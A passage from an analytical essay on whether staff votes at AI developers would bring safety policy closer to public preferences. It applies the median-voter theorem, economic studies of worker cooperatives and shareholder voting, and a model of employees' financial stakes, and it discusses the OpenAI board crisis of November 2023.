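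At a fast-growing company, hiring is likely to change the electorate more than resignations do. If a developer doubles its staff in a year, half of the voters are new, and management chose all of those new voters. This can affect results even if managers do not have votes in mind when they hire. A company that moves from research towards sales, for example, will hire more salespeople, who may view a delayed product differently from researchers. Reorganisation can also affect who gets heard. Axios reported early in 2026 that OpenAI had dismantled its mission alignment team. Members of such a team may keep their jobs and votes, but they lose the group in which they formed a common position.

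Any survey of staff therefore goes out of date quickly. Repeating it every few months, and recording respondents' length of service and type of job, would show whether staff were changing their minds or only the makeup of the staff was changing.

### The gap on each issue

Any gap the table gives in points is between experts and the public, because nobody has measured the gap between staff and the public.

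| Issue | US public | AI experts | Staff at AI developers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing development | 80% prefer safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup, 2025); 67% in Iowa and Ohio when the question mentions the global race (Stanciuc) | No matching question found | No survey; about 4% signed a call for tools to slow down later, and some have asked for a pause | Unknown |
| Testing before release | 85–87% in Iowa and Ohio want government testing (Stanciuc) | 98% of 51 invited specialists, some of them at developers, wanted companies to assess risks before release (Schuett and colleagues, 2023) | No representative survey | Probably small on whether to test; unknown on who should test and for how long |
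| Government rules | 58% worry more about too little regulation than too much (Pew Research Center) | 56% on the same question | No survey; more than 100 current and former employees backed SB 1047 | 2 points for experts; unknown for staff |
| Trust in companies | 59% have little or no confidence (Pew Research Center) | 55% overall; 39% of those at private companies | No survey | 4 points for experts overall, 20 for those at private companies; unknown for staff |
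| Effect of AI on the country | 17% expect it to be positive (Pew Research Center) | 56% on the same question | No survey; "bullish" in one journalist's judgement (Axios) | 39 points for experts; unknown for staff |

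## The median-voter argument applied to a company

Majority votes on a single scale tend to end at the median voter's favourite policy. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, proved this in 1948, and Anthony Downs made it famous in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), where he argued that two parties that care only about winning will both move towards the median voter. Applied to a company, the theorem gives a simple test of whether a staff vote would bring safety policy closer to public preferences. The test depends on how cautious the median staff member is, but nobody has measured the caution of an AI developer's staff on a numerical scale.

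### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that all the options lie on one scale, such as the number of weeks a company tests a model before release. Each voter has single-peaked preferences, which means she has one favourite point on the scale and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Everyone votes honestly between two options at a time, and anyone can propose any option. The number of voters is odd, so there is always a median voter, whose favourite is the middle one. Under these conditions, the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

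To prove this, let $s$ be the median voter's favourite and $x$ any lower option. Every voter whose favourite is $s$ or higher prefers $s$ to $x$, because $s$ either is her favourite or lies between $x$ and her favourite. Since $s$ is the median, these voters are more than half, so $s$ beats $x$. The same argument in the other direction shows that $s$ also beats any higher option.

Five employees might have favourite policies at 20, 25, 30, 80 and 95 on a scale from 0, the least cautious, to 100, the most cautious. The employees at 20, 25 and 30 would vote down a proposal to replace 30 with 50, and those at 30, 80 and 95 would vote down a proposal to replace it with 25. The employee at 30 wins both votes, with different allies each time.

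Single-peaked preferences are a reasonable assumption for many safety questions, but the assumption can fail. An engineer might rank twelve weeks of testing first, no testing second and four weeks last, because she thinks four weeks is long enough to lose customers but too short to find anything. Suppose a second employee ranks no testing first, four weeks second and twelve last, and a third ranks four weeks first, twelve second and none last. No testing then beats four weeks, four weeks beats twelve, and twelve beats no testing, each by two votes to one. No option beats both of the others, so whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the result. The same thing can happen when a vote covers several issues at once.

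The relevant median is also that of the people who vote. If only the most worried tenth of a workforce votes, the theorem predicts the policy preferred by the median member of that tenth. If votes are allocated by shares, it predicts the policy preferred by the holder of the median vote, who may not be the median person. If the employee at 20 has five shares and the other four have one each, she holds five of the nine votes, so policy ends at 20 however the others vote.

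### When the staff median is closer to the public

From here on, let $p$ be the company's present policy, $s$ the staff median and $m$ the public median (so $p$ and $s$ no longer have the meanings they had in the earlier yardstick). A binding staff vote moves policy from $p$ to $s$, so the test for a move toward the public becomes

$$|s-m| < |p-m|.$$

Three cases on the scale of 0 to 100 show what can happen.

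| Present policy $p$ | Staff median $s$ | Public median $m$ | Distance from the public before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 70 | 40 | 25 |
| 30 | 20 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| 60 | 85 | 70 | 10 | 15 |

The second vote does harm because staff want even less caution than management does, and the third because they overshoot.

Overshooting is a danger mainly at companies that are already close to the public. A vote helps when $s$ lies between $p$ and $2m-p$, the point equally far from the public on the other side. If the public is at 70, this range is 60 to 80 for a company at 60, and 30 to 110 for a company at 30. Because 110 is above the top of the scale, staff at the second company cannot overshoot by enough to do harm. Suppose the staff median is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100. A vote is then certain to help at the company at 30, but has only a one-in-three chance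 of helping at the company at 60. A careful developer therefore needs much better evidence about its staff before a vote is likely to help, and careful developers may also be the most willing to hold one.

A vote that management follows only partway can bring policy closer to public preferences than a binding vote if staff want a bigger change than the public does. In the last case of the table, policy is at 60, the public wants 70, and staff want a policy 25 points more cautious than the present one. If management concedes two-fifths of what staff want, policy moves to 70. When staff want a smaller change than the public does, as in the first case, any partial concession leaves policy further from what the public wants than a binding vote would.

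The condition does not require staff to resemble the public in general. If 50 of a company's 101 employees want a policy of 0, 50 want 100 and one wants 70, the result of the vote is 70. That matches a public median of 70, even though only one employee holds that view. The result is fragile, because if two of the employees at 100 resign, the median of the remaining 99 is 0. Resignations from a large workforce usually barely move the median, but only if many employees have views near it. To judge how stable the result is, a company therefore needs to know how many employees are close to the median as well as where the median is.

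### Strength of feeling

A majority vote counts the people on each side, regardless of how far away they are or how much they care. Among the five employees at 20, 25, 30, 80 and 95, the median is 30 and the mean is 50. If the most cautious employee moved from 95 to either 31 or 100, the median would still be 30, so the two who want much more caution have no more influence than if they wanted slightly more.

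Whether the mean would be a better target depends on how quickly people's dissatisfaction grows as policy moves away from their favourite. If each extra point bothers them equally, the median is best because it minimises the total distance. For the five employees, that total is 130 points at the median of 30 and 150 at the mean of 50. But if each extra point bothers them more than the last, so that dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, the mean is best. The squared distances add up to 6,850 at 30 and 4,850 at 50. The second assumption is more plausible where too little caution could end in disaster, since an employee who can live with a slightly hurried release may find a reckless one intolerable.

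People at the same distance may also care to different degrees. Suppose each person's dissatisfaction rises steadily with distance, but twice as fast for the two cautious employees as for the others. Counting those two double makes seven votes, with the middle one at 80, so total dissatisfaction is lowest at 80 instead of 30. This would be hard to act on, because nobody can check an employee's claim to care twice as much as her colleagues.

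Averaging the five stated preferences has a similar weakness. The employee at 30 could write down 0 and pull the result from 50 to 44, closer to what she wants. Under the median rule, nobody has a reason to lie. The employee at 80, for example, can change the median only by claiming to want less than 30, which would move policy further from what he wants.

The mean also depends on how caution is scored, and caution has no natural unit. If a different scoring turned 80 and 95 into 50 and 55 but left the lower scores alone, the mean would drop from 50 to 36 and the median would remain 30. A survey can establish fairly well how employees rank from least to most cautious, but the exact distances between them depend largely on the scoring.

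Whether counting strength of feeling brings policy closer to public preferences depends on where the public stands. If the public median is 70, the staff mean of 50 is 20 points away and the staff median of 30 is 40 points away, so counting strength of feeling would help. If the public median is 40, the two staff figures are equally close, and below 40 the staff median is closer. Anyone who prefers the staff mean because strong feelings deserve weight should in fairness also use the public's mean, which may differ from the public's median for the same reason.

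### Companies owned by their members

Economists have used the gap between the median and the mean to work out when a company should be run by vote. They judge a company by how well it serves the people it deals with and leave out bystanders, so their results bear on the public only indirectly. Hart and Moore (1998), in *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership*, compared two ways to control a firm. In a cooperative, a group of customers owns the firm and each has one vote. Under outside ownership, someone who is not a customer makes all the decisions and keeps the profit. In both, private information prevents people from renegotiating later.

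Under perfect competition, an outside owner makes the decisions that produce the greatest total benefit, because customers would otherwise go elsewhere. A cooperative usually does not, because its members can use any cost advantage over the market to shelter themselves from competition, and the median member may want something different from the average member. The cooperative does better than the outside owner when all members rank the options in the same order. They then vote unanimously for the best decision, while an outside owner typically designs the product for the marginal customer, who is about to leave, and neglects the average customer, who will stay anyway.

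Their earlier paper, *The Governance of Exchanges* (1996), similarly concluded that a cooperative becomes less efficient relative to an outside owner as competition increases and as members' interests become more skewed. The five employees are an example of skew, since the two at 80 and 95 pull the mean 20 points above the median.

The members in this theory are customers, so it applies to staff only by analogy. Investors who control an AI developer have to worry most about the employee who is about to leave. If she is a star researcher who wants faster releases, management has a reason to release faster, even if most of her colleagues would like more testing but don't plan to leave. A staff vote would give each of those colleagues the same weight as her. If she is instead a safety researcher, her possible resignation gives management a reason to be more cautious, and a vote would take away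 that influence.

Pirrong (1999), in *A Theory of Financial Exchange Organization*, objected that real cooperatives do not work like the model. He studied financial exchanges, most of which then belonged to the traders who used them. Hart and Moore had predicted that high-cost traders, when in the majority, would vote to run the exchange for profit and share the proceeds, and they thought such majorities likely. But almost all exchanges were non-profit. Pirrong argued that the majority gave way because it needed the low-cost traders, who would lose from such sharing and could threaten to leave and set up their own exchange.

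Staff at AI developers can also leave and start a rival, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. A group's share of the vote can therefore be a poor guide to its power. Twenty researchers who could start a rival may get more from management than two thousand employees who could not, and the median voter, knowing this, may vote for a compromise that keeps the twenty. On a safety question, that compromise could be closer to public preferences or further from them, depending on the views of the researchers who would be hardest to replace.

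Pirrong also complained that the model leaves out bargaining. In the example with squared distances, moving policy from 30 to 50 reduces the two cautious employees' combined dissatisfaction by 3,800 and increases that of the other three by 1,800. The two could in principle offer the three something worth more than 1,800 to them, such as a larger research budget, and everyone would be better off. Policy would then settle at the mean, 50, even though the majority initially preferred the median, 30. Such deals often fail in practice because people break promises, the terms are complicated or nobody can enforce them cheaply.

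Exchanges had procedures that made deals easier to keep. Pirrong examined the rules of the New York Stock Exchange, the Chicago Board Options Exchange and the five largest American futures exchanges. A rule change within a committee's area needed approval from a majority of that committee, then the board, then a majority of the members. Members could petition for a vote on a rule that the board had not approved. Committee work was unpaid and time-consuming, so, according to members he spoke to, the people who did it were those with the most at stake. A developer that gave an elected staff committee a veto over weakening its testing rules would give strong preferences more weight in much the same way, since the employees who cared most about testing would be the most likely to run. But if the people with the most at stake were those waiting to sell a product, they would have the same incentive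 to join.

The history of the exchanges also shows that members can bargain successfully with each other and still harm the public. The New York Stock Exchange was founded in 1792 with an agreement among brokers to fix minimum commissions, and its members kept such rules until Congress banned them in 1975. Pirrong reports that commissions then fell substantially, as did the price of membership. The brokers disagreed about many things, but they shared an interest in charging customers more. Good internal procedures bring policy closer to what members want overall, which helps outsiders only when the two groups want roughly the same things.

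### Why workers run so few companies

*Collective Choice and Control Rights in Firms* (Skillman and Dow, 2005) reports that worker-controlled firms account for less than 1 per cent of employment in most countries of North America and Western Europe. If they are rare because voting works badly in companies, it may also work badly at AI developers.

Henry Hansmann, an American legal scholar, argued in 1996 that the problem with worker control was the difficulty of reaching decisions together. Investors nearly all want the company's value to rise, so they seldom need to argue. Workers have different jobs, ages and plans, and they disagree about pay, investment and working conditions. Voting among them takes time and can produce decisions that suit many of them badly. Hansmann therefore expected worker control to do well only in small firms or where everybody does similar work, as in a law partnership.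 A large AI developer meets neither condition, since it employs thousands of people in jobs as different as research, sales, law and support.

Skillman and Dow replied that this explanation assumes that workers disagree and investors agree, without explaining why. In standard theory, investors agree because each company is a tiny part of the market for shares, so no single company's decisions affect them except through their wealth. If workers could buy and sell memberships in firms as easily, they would be unanimous for the same reason. They cannot, because changing jobs is far harder than moving money. A worker therefore has to live with her employer's decisions and cares about much more than the company's market value.

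They then assumed that voting was free and always produced an efficient policy, and still found that worker-run firms were unstable. When a firm decides many things at once and its members' preferences differ, a majority would almost always prefer some change to the present policy. If members can sell their votes, outside investors can buy out that majority by promising to make the change. This risk is smaller when investors cannot bind themselves to a promise, because members will then believe only promises of changes that would raise the firm's value. Workers who want to take over an investor-owned firm have a harder task because they must all agree on what to change.

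If an AI developer's staff get their votes through ordinary shares, they will lose power to investors as they sell, and a majority unhappy about something else might sell control of the company, including its safety policy. Votes that come with the job and can't be sold avoid this. Many successful cooperatives forbid the sale of memberships, and Skillman and Dow suggest that fear of takeover is one possible reason.

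Cooperatives also limit disagreement by choosing similar people. Skillman and Dow note that many recruit from one ethnic group or expect members to share religious or political principles. When a vote is meant to follow public preferences, choosing similar people may be worse than the disagreement it prevents. If a developer hired only people with the same outlook on AI, its votes would be quick and friendly, but the median view among its staff might be far from the public's.

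Hansmann's argument is also much weaker against a vote on one subject than against running a whole company by vote. Staff who vote twice a year on how long to test new models do not also have to settle pay, office locations and product design. They may still disagree, but because their options lie on a single scale, there is a definite majority winner, which a company that votes on everything usually lacks.

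Kremer (1997), in *Why are Worker Cooperatives So Rare?*, attributed their rarity to votes about pay. In his model, members contribute money for equipment before they know how able each will be. Output depends on ability and effort, which nobody can observe separately. Once members know their abilities, they vote on how pay should depend on output. If the median member is less able than the average, the majority votes to share income more equally, which gives everyone less reason to work hard.

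A simplified version shows how the vote sets the amount of sharing. Let a worker of ability $a$ who makes effort $e$ produce $a+e$, and let the effort cost her $e^2/2$. The cooperative pools a share $t$ of all output and divides it equally. In a large firm she keeps only $1-t$ of whatever extra effort produces, so she chooses $e=1-t$. If average ability is $\bar a$, raising $t$ slightly changes her income, net of the cost of effort, at the rate

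$$(\bar a-a)-t.$$

The first part is a member's gain from sharing with more able colleagues, and the second is her loss from everyone working less. Her favourite share is therefore $t=\bar a-a$, or zero if she is more able than average. These preferences are single-peaked, so the median member decides. If her ability is 0.3 below the average, the cooperative pools 30 per cent of output and effort falls from 1 to 0.7.

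In an investor-owned firm, the most able workers would quit if the company took that much from them. Kremer argues that members of a cooperative hesitate to leave because they would lose the dividends on their investment.

Burdín (2016), in *Equality Under Threat by the Talented*, tested these ideas with social security records from Uruguay for 1997 to 2010. Pay was more equal in worker-run firms. Allowing for age, sex, experience and type of firm, people near the bottom of the pay scale earned about 18 per cent more there than in conventional firms, and people near the top about 4 per cent less. Burdín treated a member's pay rank within the firm as a sign of ability. Members paid above their firm's median were 3.7 times as likely to quit in a given period as those below it. The difference was smaller in firms with less equal pay and among founding members. In conventional firms, for which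 he had data from 2009 to 2012, higher-paid workers were less likely to leave than others.

These results support Kremer's prediction about pay, but they don't prove that a self-interested majority caused the equality. People might choose equal pay in advance as insurance, because they don't know how productive they will turn out to be. Ran Abramitzky proposed this explanation in *The Limits of Equality* for Israel's kibbutzim, which traditionally shared income equally. He also found that productive members were the most likely to leave, and that wealthier kibbutzim could stay more equal because members had more to lose by leaving. Both theories predict that the most productive members will leave, so their departures don't show which theory is right.

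Losing able members does not seem to ruin worker-run firms either. Another study of Uruguay by Burdín, *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* (2013), found that worker-run firms were 29 per cent less likely to close in a given period than conventional ones, after excluding the smallest firms and allowing for differences in tax. In *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation*, Olsen (2013) reviewed research on survival and concluded that cooperatives are rare because people start so few of them. Workers often lack the money or credit to found a company, and a founder with a good idea can earn more by keeping ownership. Olsen acknowledges that this is only a partial explanation, since workers could avoid those obstacles by converting existing firms.

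The rarity of worker-run companies is therefore weak evidence against staff votes at AI developers, which have already raised their money and would be adding a vote to an existing business. Kremer's argument is more useful for deciding what staff should vote on. If a few researchers earn many times what the median employee does, a staff majority with power over pay would have a strong reason to redistribute it, which would give those researchers a strong reason to leave. A vote on safety policy alone would not affect their salaries, but a researcher who loses a vote on release dates can also resign. If she joins a less cautious rival, the work her colleagues voted to delay may continue there.

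## How pay, jobs and rivals affect a staff vote

An employee who votes to delay a new model may make everyone safer, but she risks her bonus, the value of her shares and perhaps her job. If a rival releases something similar, she may have taken those risks for little gain in safety. How cautiously she votes therefore depends on how much of the potential harm to others she takes into account, how much she would lose from a delay and how much safer a delay at one company would make people.

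### A model of private stakes

Let $x$ be a company's caution on a scale from 0 to 100. (Letters used earlier have new meanings here.) Each unit of caution avoids harm worth $b$. The total cost of caution is $cx^2/2$, so each extra unit costs more than the last. For example, the first week of testing may delay nothing important, but the twentieth may lose the company a whole group of customers.

The weight $h$ measures how seriously a voter takes the harm, with 1 for an ordinary member of the public. The share $s$ measures how much of the cost she feels. Rivals enter through $r$, the fraction of the avoided risk that they put back by pressing ahead. Her net benefit from caution is

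$$U(x)=h\,b\,(1-r)\,x-\frac{s\,c\,x^2}{2}.$$

One more unit of caution is worth $hb(1-r)$ to her and costs her $scx$. She wants more as long as the benefit is larger, so her favourite level is the one where the two are equal:

$$x=\frac{h\,b\,(1-r)}{s\,c}.$$

Suppose $b/c$ is 10. The table gives three voters' favourite levels when rivals put back none of the risk and when they put back half.

| Voter | $h$ | $s$ | Favourite if $r=0$ | Favourite if $r=0.5$ |
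|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | 1 | 0.2 | 50 | 25 |
| Employee with shares | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Worried employee with shares | 3 | 0.5 | 60 | 30 |

The first employee takes the danger just as seriously as the public does, but she wants less than half as much caution only because she bears more of the cost.

The values of $s$ show how heavily the cost of a delay weighs on each voter compared with the harm she counts. They are not literal shares, since nobody at a large company bears half the cost of a delay. Doubling both $h$ and $s$ would not change a voter's favourite, so an employee whose $s$ is two and a half times the public's must take the harm two and a half times as seriously to vote as the public would. Most surveys of AI experts measure only how worried people are, so they can't show how those people would vote with their own money at stake.

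Each voter's benefit rises to one peak and then falls, so the median-voter theorem applies. If 60 of a company's 101 employees want a policy level of 20 and the other 41 want a level of 60, a vote produces 20. If ten of the first group become as worried as the second, the vote produces 60. If the policy level was 30 before the vote and the public wants 50, the first result moves the policy away from the public's preference and the second moves it closer.

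A staff vote can bring policy closer to public preferences even if every voter owns shares, because the people who decide now may have even more at stake. An investor with $h=1$ who feels the whole cost wants 10. If investors had set policy at 10, a vote for 20 by staff who all own shares would narrow the gap with the public from 40 points to 30.

The stakes also affect who campaigns. When the outcome is $d$ points from a voter's favourite policy, she loses $scd^2/2$, so an employee with shares loses two and a half times as much as a member of the public at the same distance. Employees with large holdings have the most reason to vote, lobby colleagues and stand for a committee.

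### Wages, profits and public bads

A public bad is something that harms everyone, such as pollution. Firms often produce public bads because doing so raises their profits. In *Would Economic Democracy Decrease the Amount of Public Bads?* (working paper 1991, journal version 1993), the American economist John Roemer argued that more equal ownership would tend to reduce public bads. People with a large share of profits gain the most from them, and can get more produced where they also hold most of the political power.

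Yunker (2003), in *Capital Wealth Inequality and Public Bads*, sets out the version of the argument in Roemer's 1994 book *A Future for Socialism*. A household's income consists of a wage $w$ and a share $\theta$ of all profits $\pi$. Both rise with the level of the public bad, $B$, though more and more slowly. The household's utility is its income minus $\beta B^2$, where $\beta$ measures how much it dislikes the bad. Its favourite level satisfies

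$$w'(B)+\theta\,\pi'(B)=2\beta B.$$

The left side is what the household earns from a little more pollution, and the right side is the extra harm. A larger $\theta$ increases the left side, so the household accepts more pollution.

Suppose each unit of the bad adds a constant 2 to the household's wage and 100 to total profits, and that $\beta$ is 1. The household's favourite level is then $1+50\theta$. A household with no shares wants 1 unit, one with 1 per cent of profits wants 1.5, and one with 20 per cent wants 11.

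The household without shares still wants some of the public bad because its wage depends on the public bad. Employees at an AI developer are in a similar position even if they own no shares. A recruiter whose job exists because the company is growing is worse off when a delay stops that growth, and an engineer may expect a raise after a successful release. Excluding shareholders from a staff vote would therefore not remove the voters' private interest in faster development.

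Roemer's remedy was also quite different from a staff vote. He wanted to spread profits across the whole population, and ZNetwork's *We can craft a workable workplace democracy for a socialist future* notes that in the same book he explicitly rejected having workers manage firms, at least as a first step. If every citizen owns an equal share, each gets a tiny part of the profits but suffers the full harm. Employee shareholding instead gives a few thousand people a large part of one company's profits. His argument supports widening ownership, or giving votes to people with small stakes, more than it supports giving more votes to employees who already own shares.

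Yunker doubted that a larger share of profits always has this effect. Roemer's formula assumes that an extra dollar is equally valuable to everyone, however rich, and leaves out how people choose their working hours. Yunker built a model in which an extra dollar matters less to richer people and people choose how much to work. In its simplest version, a little more pollution raises every household's income by the same percentage, and that gain matters equally to rich and poor households, so the size of a household's shareholding has no effect on how much pollution it wants. In a more flexible version, a larger shareholding can make a household want more pollution or less, depending on how easily firms can replace one input with another and how readily households trade income for leisure or a cleaner environment.

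The same objection applies to the model of caution above. An early employee who has already sold enough shares to live on may care little about another million, so her large holding doesn't necessarily make her less careful. A delay may matter more to a recent recruit with a mortgage and a small grant of shares.

### Owners who care about more than money

Economists have also asked what owners vote for when they care about other people. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make money and leave good causes to individuals and governments. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, replied that this works only if individuals can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Shareholders can donate their own dividends to charity, so the company doesn't need to donate for them. But a shareholder who fears mass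 shootings may achieve far less with her dividend than a shop could by not selling high-capacity gun magazines. Releasing a dangerous AI model is a similar case, because shareholders can't use their dividends to reverse the release.

In their model, shareholders choose between a dirty policy, which earns more, and a clean one, which does no damage. Let $k$ be the profit that the clean policy gives up and $D$ the damage that it avoids. Each shareholder puts a weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, on the damage, and votes as if her vote were decisive. She votes for the clean policy if

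$$\lambda D>k.$$

If the clean policy costs $20 million and avoids $50 million of damage, every shareholder with $\lambda$ above 0.4 votes for it. The size of their holding makes no difference, because Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders feel responsible only for a share of the damage equal to their share of the company.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, dropped that assumption. Their shareholder weighs the whole gain to everyone else against her own loss. With a fraction $\alpha$ of the company, she votes clean if

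$$\lambda\,[D-(1-\alpha)k]>\alpha k.$$

With the same $20 million and $50 million, a sole owner still needs a $\lambda$ of more than 0.4. An owner of 20 per cent needs about 0.12, and an owner of 1 per cent needs less than 0.007. For someone with a tiny share of each of many companies, almost any concern for others is enough. Broccardo and colleagues conclude that majority voting produces the best policy for society if most shareholders are investors like this and care even slightly about others. Voting does nothing to reduce pollution if most care only about themselves.

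DuPont, an American chemical company, illustrates the difference. In 1984 it could have paid about $19 million to burn a toxic chemical instead of releasing it into the Ohio River, where the chemical did damage later estimated at $350 million. DuPont released it. The Bronfman family then owned about 20 per cent of the company and would have lost $3.8 million by choosing incineration, for a net gain to everybody else of about $335 million. If they valued a dollar for other people at less than about one cent, polluting was the better choice for them. A small investor with $500,000 spread over the whole American stock market would have lost 19 cents. (Broccardo and colleagues stress that the calculation is hypothetical, with no evidence that the family took part in the decision.)

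This argument is hard to apply to an employee who owns shares. Like a small investor, she owns a tiny fraction of the company, but that fraction may be most of her wealth. Suppose a delay would cost the company $10 billion and save other people from $60 billion of harm. An employee who owned 0.001% of the company would lose $100,000. By the 2022 paper's reasoning, she would vote for the delay if her $\lambda$ were above roughly 0.000002, as nearly anyone's would be. By the 2017 paper's reasoning, her $\lambda$ would have to be above 0.17.

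How an employee would vote depends on how she reacts to very large harms spread over many strangers. If her concern grows in proportion to the number of people at risk, her shares will hardly affect her vote, and a staff vote would be cautious. If her concern levels off, $100,000 may well decide her vote. Hart and Zingales cite experimental evidence on dispersed benefits to support the view that concern levels off. Both papers' calculations also leave out the fact that losing most of one's savings hurts more per dollar than losing 19 cents. The second view therefore seems more realistic for staff, although nobody appears to have tested it on them.

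Voting can also produce too much caution. Broccardo and colleagues note that small shareholders who count the avoided damage but ignore the cost to other owners will vote for measures that are too strict. In the numerical example, the public wants 50, partly because most of the cost falls on others. If $b$ and $c$ include everyone's benefits and costs, the best policy overall is 10, which is what someone who counted both in full ($h=1$ and $s=1$) would choose. The true optimum is probably above 10, since some of the profit a cautious company loses goes to a rival and is not lost to society as a whole. Still, an employee who votes for 20 may be closer to the public interest than a worried colleague, though further from public opinion.

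Governments may also react to such votes. In *Voting on Public Goods*, Döttling, Levit and colleagues (2024) model a country in which citizens first vote on a subsidy for a public good, such as lower emissions, and shareholders then vote on how much of it each company provides. Before any subsidy, a shareholder's preferred level is her benefit divided by her stake and by the rate at which costs rise. The formula for caution has the same form. If the subsidy works perfectly, the shareholders' votes don't affect the outcome, because citizens anticipate them and adjust the subsidy until companies provide what the median citizen wants.

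Votes inside companies do matter when subsidies also attract useless spending, as real subsidies do. Suppose the median citizen wants 50 units of useful spending, and every dollar of it that a subsidy pays for comes with 50 cents of waste. Companies that pursue only profit end up at 33. If their median shareholder wants 20, they end up at 40, and if she wants 60, they end up at 53. So even shareholders who want far less than the public can bring companies closer to what the public wants, because citizens then rely less on a wasteful subsidy. But when the median shareholder wants 60, citizens think the companies are doing too much, and they replace the subsidy with a tax. Döttling and colleagues compare this with the laws that many American states passed against environmental and social investing. A staff vote for strict AI safety could provoke a similar reaction from a government that wants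 faster AI development.

### OpenAI in November 2023

The largest staff revolt at an AI developer was over who should run the company. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Sam Altman would leave as chief executive and director, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would stand in for him. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* quotes the board as saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The board gave no examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

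By Monday the board had replaced Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. Staff then sent the board a letter demanding that all the directors resign, that the board appoint two new independent directors and that Altman and Brockman return. They warned that they might otherwise join the two men at Microsoft. According to the letter's text in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), Microsoft had assured them that it had a position for every OpenAI employee.

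By the end of that day, 747 of 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not independently confirm that every signature came from an employee. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed; he had taken part in the board's decision and now regretted it. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

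Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced a deal that brought Altman back as chief executive. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, whom the staff had suggested in their letter, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined.

Many employees had a lot of money at stake. Before the dismissal, OpenAI had been arranging for staff to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned. On this reading, staff signed because their shares would have become nearly worthless if OpenAI had lost its workforce. The outside directors owned no shares, so they had a low $s$ in the model and could risk the company's value without losing money themselves.

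Money can't fully explain why so many OpenAI employees signed the letter. Only 23 didn't sign, so many recent recruits must have signed even though they had little or nothing ready to sell. Some staff were loyal to Altman or thought the directors had acted incompetently. Staff alleged in the letter that the board had told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. An employee who had spent years on that mission could object to this without thinking about shares. Noam Brown, a researcher who signed, wrote that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" unless Altman and Greg Brockman returned.

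Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, gave a different explanation in 2024. She said staff believed they had to choose between his immediate return and the company's collapse, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him. Signers gave their names, so anyone who didn't sign could expect colleagues to notice. A secret ballot might have produced a smaller majority, but the lead was so large that the result would probably have been the same.

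The threat to move to Microsoft also changed the choice for employees who agreed with the board. Suppose an employee thought Altman was moving too fast. Keeping him out of OpenAI would have prevented little harm if hundreds of colleagues were about to rebuild the same models at Microsoft. In the model, $r$ would have been close to 1 and her preferred level of caution at OpenAI close to 0, however worried she was. She might then have signed to keep the work under OpenAI's non-profit board, because Microsoft had no such board.

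It is doubtful whether the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal was about caution. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. However, Helen Toner, a former board member, accused Altman of, among other things, giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whichever account is right, nobody asked the staff how much testing they wanted.

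No poll at the time appears to have asked a representative sample of the public whether Altman should return. Pew found that most Americans distrusted AI companies, so they might have sympathized with a board that tried to restrain one, but they might also have disliked seeing directors dismiss a chief executive without explaining why. We therefore can't tell whether the staff moved OpenAI towards public preferences or away from them. The case does show that nearly all of a workforce may support the choice that protects their shares, and that an observer can't tell afterwards how much each of their reasons mattered.

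### Staff shares before and after a flotation

By 2026, staff at the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had even more at stake. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that both companies had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its current and former employees and its investors together held about 47 per cent, and Microsoft and the non-profit held most of the rest. That month, employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

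At Anthropic, the median employee's shareholding matters more for a staff vote than the co-founders' shareholdings do, but much less is publicly known about it. If a few hundred early recruits own most of the staff's shares, the median voter could have quite a small stake in a ballot where each employee has one vote.

The timing of a vote may matter as much as the size of the holdings. Before a listing, employees can sell shares only when the company arranges it, and a delayed release might lower the price they get when they first sell. Companies usually also forbid staff to sell for some months after the listing. After that, an employee can sell part of her holding and buy a broad fund, which makes her more like the small investor in Broccardo and colleagues' example. If this reduced $s$ from 0.5 to 0.3, her preferred level of caution would rise from 20 to 33 with no change in her opinions.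 A company that wants its staff to give less weight to the share price when they vote on safety should therefore avoid holding the vote in the months just before a listing.

Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, and that other staff had pledged to donate shares worth billions of dollars. A pledge makes an employee's own comfort depend less on the share price, but a fall in the price would still shrink her donations. If she hopes to fund malaria treatment or AI safety research, she may mind that as much as a personal loss. Pledges could therefore have less effect on how staff vote on a delay than on the reasons they give for opposing it.

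### Slowing alone and slowing together

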